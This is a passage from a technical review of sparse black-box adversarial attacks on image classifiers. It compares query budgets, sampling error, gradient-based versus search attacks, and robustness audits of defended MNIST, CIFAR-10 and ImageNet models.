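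The median also stops being informative once an attack fails on more than half of the images, because it then equals the budget. At 150 pixels, JSMA with estimated gradients had a median of 2,460 on VGG, where it succeeded on 58.8% of images, and 10,000 on ResNet-50, where it succeeded on 49.4%. The mean rose much less, from 4,692 to 5,617. Plotting success rate against queries avoids having to choose between the median and the mean.

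### What counts as a query

The JSMA baseline tests a finished image after every ten queries, but Croce and colleagues don't count these tests. A reported 10,000 queries is therefore about 11,000. The omission favours the baseline, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion.

A much larger discrepancy appears in their experiments on universal patches, which must work on many images. The main text gives a budget of 100,000 queries, but the appendix describes 100,000 iterations with 30 images submitted in each. If each image counts as one query, the total is 3 million.

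Query counts should also include every restart. Five runs of 10,000 queries use as many queries as one run of 50,000, and Croce and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal when they compare Sparse-RS with CornerSearch on MNIST.

Some attacks also use queries on other images first. Zhou and colleagues trained RLGPA's planner on 120 CIFAR-10 images, froze it, and then attacked 100 others with a limit of 2,000 queries each. The attacks left a median of 26 colour values changed, but training the planner had used up to 240,000 queries. That is as many as 2,400 extra queries for each of the 100 attacks, more than the attack itself was allowed, though it would be at most 2.4 each if the same planner were used for 100,000 attacks.

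### Stopping a long run early

Sparse-RS scales its schedule to the query budget. With 150 pixels and the usual ImageNet setting, runs planned for 10,000 and 1,000 queries exchange these numbers of pixels:

| Query | Run planned for 10,000 | Run planned for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 9 |
| 150 | 11 | 5 |
| 300 | 9 | 4 |
| 900 | 7 | 2 |

The shorter run would probably have the higher success rate at 1,000 queries, because by then it is adjusting a nearly finished image.

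RLGPA has a similar problem. Its planner takes the remaining share of the budget as input, so at query 10,000 it may act differently with a 20,000-query budget than with a 10,000-query budget.

### Scores and labels

Zhou and colleagues do not compare RLGPA's query counts with those of score-based attacks, because a score vector contains much more information than a label. This extra information can make a large difference. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to full scores almost always succeeded. Those were dense attacks, so the gap may be a different size for sparse ones.

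The amount of information returned is only part of the explanation. Sparse-RS reduces each score vector to a yes-or-no answer about whether the loss fell. A label-only attack also gets a yes-or-no answer, but near the original image that answer hardly ever changes.

Extra information also helps only if the attack can use it. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that return confidence for only the top class. In targeted tests, the adapted attack mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

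### Queries and waiting time

An attacker can send several queries at once if none of them depends on the answers to the others. GreedyPixel's eight colour trials at a pixel are independent in this way. BruSLeAttack can send its ten starting masks together, but after that each proposal depends on the last answer. In the ImageNet test by Wang and colleagues, this reverses the order of the two attacks:

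| | Average queries | Approximate rounds of waiting | Time at 0.05 seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLeAttack | 913 | 904 | 45 seconds |
| GreedyPixel | 980 | 122 | 6 seconds |

The 0.05 seconds is an invented figure, and it assumes that eight images take no longer than one. BruSLeAttack is cheaper if the service charges per image, and GreedyPixel is faster if the attacker is waiting for a single result. The difference in speed mostly disappears in a laboratory, where experimenters can fill each batch by attacking hundreds of images in parallel. RLGPA tests up to 32 groups per decision, but it has to run these tests in order because it builds each candidate on the last accepted one.

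Query counts leave out the time the attacker's own computation takes. Suya and colleagues compared two dense label-only attacks on 100 ImageNet images. A Bayesian method succeeded more often for the same small number of queries, but RayS, a simpler search, did far better for the same running time. When the attacker had the model's full scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures.

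### Typical budgets

These are the limits per image in the main experiments on sparse pixel attacks, with STROKE's solid rectangles included:

| Access | Dataset | Goal | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 10,000 (Sparse-RS); 20,000 (GreedyPixel); 17,000 to nearly 500,000 (CornerSearch, depending on how its sampling is counted) |
| Score-based | CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 500 (BruSLeAttack) |
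| Score-based | ImageNet | Untargeted | 5,000 (BruSLeAttack, Pixle); 10,000 (Sparse-RS, STROKE); 20,000 (GreedyPixel); 600,000 (CornerSearch) |
| Score-based | ImageNet | Targeted | 10,000 (BruSLeAttack); 100,000 (Sparse-RS); 450,000 (CornerSearch) |
| Label-only | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 500 (SparseEvo, RLGPA) |
| Label-only | CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 2,000 (SparseEvo, RLGPA) |
| Label-only | ImageNet | Untargeted | 5,000 (SparseEvo, RLGPA) |
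| Label-only | ImageNet | Targeted | 20,000 (SparseEvo, RLGPA) |

The label-only papers use the same query budgets, so their results are easier to compare. The score-based budgets for targeted attacks on ImageNet differ by a factor of ten even excluding CornerSearch, so "succeeds within the query budget" means something different in each paper.

### Sampling error

Most of the ImageNet experiments use between 100 and 500 images. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

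$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

RLGPA's targeted attack on ResNet-50 reached a sparsity of 0.005 or less on 151 of 200 images, or 75.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.5% to 81.5%. SparseEvo's rate on the same task was 29.0%, with an interval of 22.7% to 35.3%. Sampling error cannot explain this 46.5-point gap, but it could easily explain a gap of three points.

| Images | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 90% success |
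|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | ± 5.9 points |
| 200 | ± 6.9 points | ± 4.2 points |
| 500 | ± 4.4 points | ± 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | ± 1.9 points |

The formula gives intervals that are too narrow near 0% and 100%. It also assumes independent trials. BruSLeAttack's targeted test on ImageNet used 200 images with five target classes each. The resulting 1,000 attacks are not independent, since an image that resists one target may resist the others. If the correlation between attacks on the same image were 0.3, the test would be about as precise as one with 455 independent attacks.

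Two attacks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose A fools 15 more images than B out of 500, a lead of three points. If A alone fooled 20 images and B alone fooled 5, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the numbers were 55 and 40, the lead would be the same but the probability would be about 15%. This is the exact McNemar test, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for its comparisons. Readers need the result for each image to run it, so published success rates alone are not enough.

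Mean query counts are also less certain than they look. In the Sparse-RS test on VGG with 50 pixels, about nine of the 380 images account for a third of the mean. The number of such images varies from sample to sample, which gives the mean a standard error of about 75 queries, compared with a spread of 43 between runs with different random seeds. Repeating an attack on the same images therefore misses the larger source of error, which is the choice of images.

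### What the reviews found

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al.) uses its three conditions for success (wrong label, query limit, distance limit) to check comparisons between papers. In one example, the reported success rates on an ImageNet network were 100% for ZO-ADMM and 92.2% for Square Attack, but only Square Attack had to keep its changes within a set size. The paper's results table gives 98% for ZO-ADMM, which doesn't affect the argument. The paper also warns that median distortion alone does not show how many images the attack succeeded on.

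The review's scheme records whether an attack has a query limit, but not how large the limit is. Readers can therefore use it to rule out bad comparisons, but not to confirm that a comparison is good. For example, the label-only attacks SurFree and QEBA get the same code, although the results the review quotes use 500 queries for SurFree and 10,000 for QEBA.

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and grouped them by what the attacker knows. Only one was designed for services that return scores for just the top few classes, which the review considers the most likely case in practice. They also found that papers often give a new attack more resources than its baselines. One paper had compared ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models, with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates, by first trying images that fooled them:

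| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | Four | 100% | 117 |

The comparison between GreedyPixel and BruSLeAttack has the same weakness, because only GreedyPixel used a surrogate. Nobody appears to have tested BruSLeAttack with one.

Suya and colleagues also found that about 35% of images were easy enough for Square Attack to succeed with its first query, which is random noise chosen without any feedback. Papers on sparse attacks should similarly report the success rate of the first random set of pixels as a baseline, so that readers can see how much the search adds.

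*BlackboxBench* (2023) puts 29 query-based attacks into one codebase and runs them on the same datasets. For sparse attacks, the closest recent equivalent is *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which reruns Sparse-RS, GreedyPixel and several gradient-based attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and five ImageNet models. To avoid tuning attacks to the test images, it chooses their settings on a separate set of images. It measures computation in units of 10,000 forward passes and counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so 10,000 steps take one unit for Sparse-RS and three for a gradient-based attack.

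The benchmark is not neutral, because it also introduces its own attack, and it leaves out BruSLeAttack. Its main results are robust accuracies after a fixed number of steps, which don't rank black-box attacks by the queries they need. There appears to be no independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that ranks the sparse score-based and label-only attacks this way.

### The minimum to report

For its query numbers to be comparable with another paper's, a paper should give at least:

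- what the model returns for each query, and any surrogates or earlier attacks the method relies on;
- the pixel budget, and whether it counts pixels or colour values;
- the query budget for one image, with restarts, starting images and success checks included, and whether the attack's schedule depends on it;
- the number of images, how they were chosen, and the success rate with a confidence interval;
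- the mean and median over all images with failures charged the full budget, plus the curve of success against queries;
- the number of rounds that must run in sequence, and the running time on named hardware;
- the outcome and query count for every image, which let readers recompute the averages and run paired tests.

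## Controlled comparisons with gradient-based sparse attacks

Early comparisons mostly found that search needed to change fewer pixels than gradient-based attacks, even though an attacker who can compute gradients has more information than one who can only submit images. Newer gradient-based attacks have since matched search on small undefended models and outperformed it on ImageNet.

### CornerSearch against SparseFool, JSMA and PGD0

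Croce and Hein ran CornerSearch and several white-box attacks, including JSMA and SparseFool, on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. JSMA changes the pixels that rank highest on a saliency map. SparseFool keeps the total size of the changes small, which also tends to limit how many pixels change.

| | CornerSearch | SparseFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: success rate | 97.38% | 100% | 99.6% |
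| MNIST: median pixels | 7 | 12 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 99.56% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10: median pixels | 2 | 12 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10: mean pixels | 2.75 | 16.10 | 54.5 |

CornerSearch failed on a few images because it stopped at 50 pixels, but these failures were too few to explain the gap between the medians.

On Restricted ImageNet, it changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but took about 55 times as long. SparseFool also succeeded on every image.

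The third competing attack, PGD0, takes a step along the gradient, keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest changes and restores the rest. On Restricted ImageNet, with a limit of 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%. The test used only 89 images, so CornerSearch's lead over SparseFool was 13 images.

The gradient-based attack PGD0 already outperformed search in some 2019 comparisons. On the MNIST network in the table, PGD0 with 20 steps and 10 restarts was the strongest attack at every tested budget of four pixels or more. On the MNIST network in a second pair of undefended networks, it reduced robust accuracy to 3.6% with 15 pixels, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch. On the CIFAR-10 network in that pair, CornerSearch was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 2.2% with 10 pixels, compared with 7.0% for PGD0.

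### Sparse-RS against gradients on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues made a stronger claim for Sparse-RS, which beat every white-box attack in their untargeted ImageNet test. These are robust errors on 500 images, of which the networks misclassified roughly a quarter before any attack:

| Limit | Attack | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | JSMA | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| 50 pixels | PGD0 | 87.0% | 81.2% |
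| 50 pixels | Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| 50 colour values | SparseFool | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 50 colour values | FMN | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| 50 colour values | PDPGD | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 50 colour values | Sparse-RS | 92.8% | 88.8% |

An evaluator who used only PGD0 would have estimated the ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 50 pixels to be 18.8%, but Sparse-RS lowered that estimate to 4.2%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, regardless of how much computation each attack used.

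The margin is much narrower for colour values. PDPGD, which replaces the count of changed values with a function that can be optimised with gradients, came within 3.2 percentage points of Sparse-RS on VGG and within 1.6 points, or eight of 500 images, on ResNet-50. PDPGD and FMN are minimum-change attacks, so testing them at a single limit probably favours Sparse-RS. The library that Croce and colleagues used had no version of PDPGD for whole pixels, so the pixel half of the table lacks the strongest gradient-based attack from the colour-value half.

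JSMA's poor result is weak evidence about how useful gradients are in general. The version in this test changes one pixel per gradient and never restores it, so it computes only 50 gradients and cannot correct an early mistake.

In targeted attacks, Sparse-RS did better when the limit was on whole pixels, but a gradient-based attack was already ahead when the limit was on colour values. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD0. With 150 colour values, PDPGD succeeded on 92.8% and 94.2%, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

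### Why PGD0 stalls

Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's difficulty with sparse attacks to the shape of the allowed set. PGD works well for dense attacks, where projecting a step back onto the allowed set usually changes it only a little. Under a pixel budget, the projection undoes the step at all but $k$ pixels.

PGD0 first moves the current image $x^{(i-1)}$ to

$$z = x^{(i-1)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1},$$

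where $L$ is now the loss of the true class, which the attack tries to raise, and $\eta$ is the step size. It then clips $z$ to the valid range, which gives $c$, and ranks each pixel $i$ by

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-c_{ij})^2,$$

with $x$ as the original image. The $k$ pixels with the highest $\phi_i$ keep their clipped colours, and all the others return to their original ones.

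Suppose PGD0 attacks a grey image with $k = 1$ and two pixels, A and B, that both start at 0.2. It has already raised A to 0.6, but the slope is now three times as steep for B, so the next step would raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.3. A's total change would then be 0.5 and B's would be 0.3, so PGD0 keeps A and resets B to 0.2. B starts each later step from 0.2 again and is never selected, because PGD0 keeps no record of B's steeper slope in earlier steps.

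Longer steps help B because, once A is fully white, B can replace it only if a single step would raise B by at least 0.8 more than A. But steps that long can replace many pixels at once based on slopes measured at one point, and PGD0 keeps the result whether or not the loss has improved. Not checking the loss may matter as much as the projection, since the gradient-guided search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* became much weaker without such a check.

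### Sparse-PGD keeps a score for every pixel

A gradient-based attack can avoid the first problem by remembering what the gradient favoured. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the change to an image into two parts:

$$\delta = p \odot m.$$

Here $p$ stores a colour change for every pixel, including those the attack is not using, and $m$ is a mask with at most $k$ ones. To choose the mask, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel. At each step, it adjusts the scores along the gradient and then switches on the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. In the example above, B's score would keep rising while B was switched off, until it overtook A's. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new random scores.

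The "projected" version updates colours only at the pixels in the mask, while the "unprojected" version updates them at every pixel, weighted by the scores.

Zhong and Liu tested these parts one at a time on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with 20 pixels. A single run of PGD0 left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Separating colours from positions weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random restarts of the scores lowered it to 18.1%. Sparse-PGD still projects to $k$ pixels at every step, so projection alone cannot explain why PGD0 is weaker. The larger problem seems to be that PGD0 loses its information about the unused pixels at each step.

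On an undefended ResNet-18, the projected version drew level with Sparse-RS but did not beat it. The table gives robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CornerSearch (1,000 images) | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
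| PGD0 | 11.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| SparseFool, cut back to the limit | 40.6% | 25.3% | 17.5% |

PGD0 had a generous budget here of up to 15,000 steps per image, with five restarts of 300 steps for each of ten objectives (one untargeted and nine targeting specific classes).

At 15 pixels or more, the best attacks all reach zero, so the test can no longer separate them. The same happens on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 200 pixels and 500 test images. Sparse-RS and projected Sparse-PGD each failed on one image, but not the same one, since at least one attack succeeded on every image.

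When allowed to change 600 pixels in images of German traffic signs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, Sparse-RS left a robust accuracy of 18.0%, while both versions of Sparse-PGD left 0.3%. Zhong and Liu suggest that gradients help more when there are more pixels to choose from.

The settings of Sparse-RS may also have contributed. Zhong and Liu set $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ to 0.8, whereas Croce and colleagues used 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ordinary models. At 0.8, a search with 600 pixels starts by exchanging 240 at a time and is still exchanging 24 at a time at the end. It never gets down to changing one or two pixels at a time, which is when a search usually succeeds on a difficult image.

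Gradients have a clearer advantage in short runs. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS by a wide margin with fewer than about 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. They counted a gradient step and a query as one step each, although a gradient step takes more computation than a query.

### σ-zero lets the number of changes vary

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, avoid a fixed number of places altogether. Their attack is a minimum-change attack that replaces the count of changed colour values with a smooth approximation:

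$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full unit, while a change of 0.03 counts as 0.47 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. Because this function has a slope, the attack can follow its gradient towards fewer changes.

Each step of σ-zero does four things:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus $\hat{\ell}_0/d$. The loss drops to zero once the model is wrong, and from then on only the number of changes matters.
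2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, then take a step. The step size starts at 1, so the most influential colour value can move across the whole range at once.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise $\tau$ if the image fools the model and lower it if it does not.

In the two-pixel example, A and B could both stay in the image until the rising threshold removed the one with the smaller change.

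The resets in step 3 are essential. With the smooth count but without the resets or the other refinements, the attack changed a median of more than 3,000 of the 3,072 colour values in CIFAR-10 images, most of them by tiny amounts. That test appears to cover only models trained to resist attacks. The paper labels one of these models with the code of its undefended network, but the figures match a defended model.

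Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero directly with Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and PGD0. They limited the number of colour values and stopped σ-zero as soon as it found an error within the limit. The gradient-based attacks had 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries, and a second test raised these to 5,000 and 10,000. The table gives robust error for the two undefended models, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with the smaller budget first in each pair:

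| Attack | CIFAR-10, 24 values | ImageNet, 100 values | ImageNet, 150 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 68.6% / not run | not run | not run |
| Sparse-RS | 99.7% / 99.9% | 89.3% / 94.2% | 91.5% / 95.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 99.8% / 99.9% | 95.4% / 97.3% | 98.5% / 99.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 97.8% / 99.7% | 93.6% / 93.6% | 97.8% / 98.5% |
| σ-zero | 99.2% / 99.8% | 99.7% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

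On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS performed as well as any of the gradient-based attacks. It also took little compute, averaging about 80 queries per image at the smaller budget, while σ-zero used about 220 forward and backward passes.

σ-zero clearly outperformed Sparse-RS on ImageNet. With the larger budget and 100 values, σ-zero fooled the model on all 1,000 images, while Sparse-RS failed on 58. Chance cannot explain this gap, because σ-zero succeeded on every image where the two attacks had different outcomes. In a separate run with 1,000 steps, σ-zero reached a 95.9% success rate with 50 values, higher than Sparse-RS reached with 100 values and 10,000 queries.

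The early result therefore does not hold on ImageNet when the limit applies to colour values. There is less evidence for limits on whole pixels. At 50 pixels on an ordinary ResNet-50, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a robust accuracy of 5.3% after Sparse-RS and 3.3% after its own gradient-guided search, which suggests that gradients give a smaller advantage in this setting.

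Results for the older attacks depend heavily on how experimenters ran them. In Croce and Hein's reimplementation, SparseFool succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and changed a median of 12 pixels. In the run by Cinà and colleagues, on a different undefended network, its median perturbation changed all 3,072 colour values, and it reached an error of only 56.6%. When a search outperforms SparseFool, the reason may therefore be that SparseFool was poorly configured.

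### Label-only search beside gradients

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, which introduced SparseEvo, used PGD0 as "an ideal case baseline" and concluded that an attack using only labels could achieve comparable success. PGD0 was a reasonable choice in 2022, since Croce and Hein had found it to be the best of the fast attacks. But a label-only attack that matches PGD0 may still be much weaker than the best attack possible with gradients.

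Zhou and colleagues include both PGD0 and σ-zero as references in their tests of RLGPA. These are success rates on 200 ImageNet images, with RLGPA at its full query budget:

| Test | Sparsity limit | σ-zero | PGD0 | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 0.001 | 100% | 74.0% | 89.0% |
| ViT, untargeted | 0.001 | 100% | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 0.001 | 60.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
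| ViT, targeted | 0.001 | 57.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 0.005 | 100% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT, targeted | 0.005 | 98.0% | 41.5% | 73.0% |

RLGPA uses only predicted labels, yet it did better than PGD0 in every row. Part of its lead may arise because it can restore each colour value separately, while PGD0 in its original form changes whole pixels.

RLGPA's sparsity is comparable to that of the white-box attack PGD0 but not to that of σ-zero, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as comparable to both. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, RLGPA changed a median of about 60 colour values and σ-zero about 15. In targeted attacks, the medians were about 510 and 135. The published σ-zero is untargeted, so its targeted figure comes from an extension that Zhou and colleagues wrote, and a better extension might widen the gap.

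### Steps, passes and queries

Zhou and colleagues leave the white-box attacks out of their query rankings because a gradient step is not a query to the victim. Other papers convert between the two. A query takes one forward pass through the network, and a gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass. Cinà and colleagues count the backward pass as one unit, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two. The choice of budget has favoured different sides in different papers:

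| Test | Limit for Sparse-RS | Limit for the gradient-based attack | The same limit in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, untargeted | 10,000 queries | PGD0: 2,000 steps | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Croce and colleagues, untargeted | 10,000 queries | PDPGD: 1,000 steps | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Croce and colleagues, targeted | 100,000 queries | PDPGD: 10,000 steps | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Zhong and Liu | 10,000 queries | Sparse-PGD: 10,000 steps | 20,000 to 30,000 |
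| Cinà and colleagues, smaller budget | 2,000 queries | σ-zero: 1,000 steps | 2,000 to 3,000 |

Croce and colleagues gave the search more computation than the competing attacks, while Zhong and Liu gave it less. Cinà and colleagues used the most nearly equal budgets, so their ImageNet result is the best evidence that gradient-based attacks are now ahead. Even there, Sparse-RS was still improving, gaining five points at 100 values when its budget rose from 2,000 to 10,000 queries.

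Running time is also inconclusive. On the ImageNet ResNet-18 with 100 values, Sparse-RS averaged 0.32 seconds and 390 passes per image, while σ-zero averaged 0.06 seconds and 190 passes. Sparse-RS therefore took more than twice as long per pass, although it never runs a backward pass. Much of this difference probably comes from the code and how it fills each batch.

Counting passes makes sense for an evaluator who has the model's weights and wants the tightest bound on its robustness for a given amount of computation, but not for an attacker who has only scores. That attacker would need roughly 150,000 queries to measure one ImageNet gradient, one colour value at a time. In the test with 100 values, σ-zero used an average of about 95 gradients per image, which would take the attacker about 14 million queries.

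## Audits of models claimed to resist sparse changes

A search that ignores a defended model's weights is useful even though auditors usually have them, because a defence can make the gradient a poor guide to the model's errors without removing those errors.

In an invented example, a network's first layer ignores faint greys, so raising a black pixel to brightness $p$ changes the margin from 1 to $1 - 2\max(0,\, p - 0.3)$. The slope is zero at $p = 0$, so a gradient-based attack that starts from the original image gets no signal to change the pixel. But turning the pixel white lowers the margin to −0.4, which is an error, and a search finds this error as soon as it tries white at that pixel.

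Gradients can also be too expensive to compute, or they can point the wrong way. Random search still works in all these cases because it depends only on whether the loss fell. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* quantifies the difference with a simple model of a 1,024-pixel image. Fifty of the pixels help the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps pixels at random and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. Real pixels don't contribute equally and independently, as they do in this model, but the gap is large enough that a difference should remain without these simplifications.

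### Digit models that optimise before they answer

In the paper that introduced Pointwise, Schott and colleagues also proposed two MNIST classifiers, ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and Binary ABS. ABS learns to generate images of each digit, then labels an input by finding which digit's generator can best reproduce it. Each prediction takes 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

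An attacker who wanted the gradient would have to differentiate through this whole inner optimisation, which is too expensive. The original test of sparse robustness therefore used Pointwise, with ten restarts. Croce and colleagues later attacked both models with CornerSearch, using 50,000 queries, and with five Sparse-RS runs of 10,000 queries each. These are the robust errors on 100 images with $k = 12$:

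| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 55% | 51% |

The models' robust accuracy is therefore at most 45% and 49%, rather than the 69% and 77% estimated with Pointwise. A hundred images is a small sample, and the Pointwise figures come from the original paper, but the drops of 24 and 28 percentage points are more than three times their standard error. Testing at a single $k$ favours Sparse-RS over the two minimum-change attacks, but this doesn't matter much in an audit because the errors Sparse-RS found are real either way.

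CornerSearch and Pointwise work quite differently but gave similar results, and both missed a large share of the errors. An evaluator who ran only these two might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the results were accurate.

Rounding pixels to black or white did not protect Binary ABS from Sparse-RS either. On greyscale images, Sparse-RS only sets pixels to black or white, so the rounding does not alter its changes.

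### An MNIST model that only looks robust to gradients

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. The resulting model is named after the limit on the attack. L∞ training limits how far each colour value can move, L2 training the Euclidean length of the whole change, L1 training the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 training the number of changed pixels.

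Croce and Hein tested four such MNIST models on 500 images with $k = 15$. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Training | No attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | Pointwise | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| L∞ | 98.5% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 99.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| L0, against PGD0 | 96.4% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 55.8% | 39.8% |

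CornerSearch fooled the L∞ model on every image, although this model was the most robust of the four against SparseFool. Even Pointwise, which uses only labels, reduced its accuracy to 1.6%, far below the ordinary model's 25.6%. L∞ training seems to have made the model easier to fool with a few extreme pixels while making this weakness hard for gradient-based attacks to find. The invented example above suggests a likely mechanism. A network can resist small changes by learning to ignore any brightness below a threshold, which flattens the slope around the original image, but a fully white pixel still exceeds the threshold.

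The L2 model shows the opposite pattern. PGD0 reduced its robust accuracy to 34.0%, while CornerSearch reduced it only to 55.4%. CornerSearch ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one alone. When no single pixel has much effect, that ranking may be poor at identifying which 15 pixels to change together. An evaluator who used only CornerSearch would have overestimated this model's robust accuracy by at least 21 percentage points.

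PGD0 is the weakest attack in the table on the L0 model, although it is the strongest on the ordinary and L2 models. Croce and Hein had trained the L0 model against PGD0, and much of the resistance it learned was specific to that attack.

The same happened on CIFAR-10, but it took longer to discover. Under CornerSearch with $k = 10$, a network trained against PGD0 had a robust accuracy of 46.0%, more than three times that of any other network tested. Zhong and Liu later trained another architecture against PGD0 with the same settings, and its robust accuracy under Sparse-RS was 16.1%. Every L∞, L2 and L1 model in their tests at that budget was more robust. The change of architecture may explain some of the drop, but training against PGD0 no longer showed an advantage.

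### CIFAR-10 models and a ranking that changed

Croce and colleagues ran a similar test on two public CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, one with L2 training and one with L1 training. These are robust errors at $k = 24$:

| Limit | Attack | L2 model | L1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels | PGD0 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| 24 pixels | CornerSearch | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| 24 pixels | Sparse-RS | 85.7% | 81.0% |
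| 24 colour values | PDPGD | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| 24 colour values | FMN | 52.9% | 28.2% |
| 24 colour values | CornerSearch | 43.2% | 29.4% |
| 24 colour values | Sparse-RS | 63.4% | 38.3% |

When the number of pixels an attack can change is limited, the L2 model looks more robust than the L1 model under PGD0 and CornerSearch, but less robust under Sparse-RS. A weak attack can therefore give the wrong ranking of two defences as well as the wrong scores.

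PGD0 is a weak attack even on ordinary models, though, so these networks may still have had useful gradients. Zhong and Liu tested what appears to be the same L1 model with Sparse-PGD, their stronger gradient-based attack. With 20 pixels, Sparse-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 25.0% for Sparse-RS. Its result was also lower than the 19.0% that Croce and colleagues reached with 24 pixels. Sparse-PGD now outperforms Sparse-RS on L1 and L2 models, so the 2022 figures also overstated the defence's robustness.

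### BruSLeAttack on defended ImageNet models

Vo and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and also a model protected by Random Noise Defense, which adds random noise to each input before classifying it. They used 500 correctly classified images and 5,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the accuracy that remained after Sparse-RS and then after BruSLeAttack:

| Pixels | L∞ training | L2 training | Random noise |
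|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.8% / 42.2% | 89.8% / 88.4% | 90.8% / 85.0% |
| 60 | 19.0% / 18.4% | 75.8% / 73.8% | 73.6% / 61.0% |
| 100 | 12.2% / 11.8% | 68.4% / 66.4% | 56.8% / 42.6% |

BruSLeAttack was the stronger attack in every case, by at most 2.4 points on the adversarially trained models and by 6 to 14 points on the model with random noise. The larger lead may be because BruSLeAttack's weights combine evidence from many queries, so one misleading answer affects them less. Neither search averages repeated answers, which would be the obvious way to attack a defence based on random noise, so the remaining accuracy of 42.6% is probably well above what a determined attacker would leave.

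L2 training and random noise look about equally good when the attack can change 20 pixels, but they differ by 24 points at 100 pixels. Testing only at a small budget would have missed the difference.

Over all images, including those the models got wrong before the attack, robust accuracy with 100 pixels was about 38% for the L2 model and 7% for the L∞ model. Both numbers come from search alone, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a good gradient-based attack would lower the L2 model's accuracy further.

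### What random search adds to Sparse-AutoAttack

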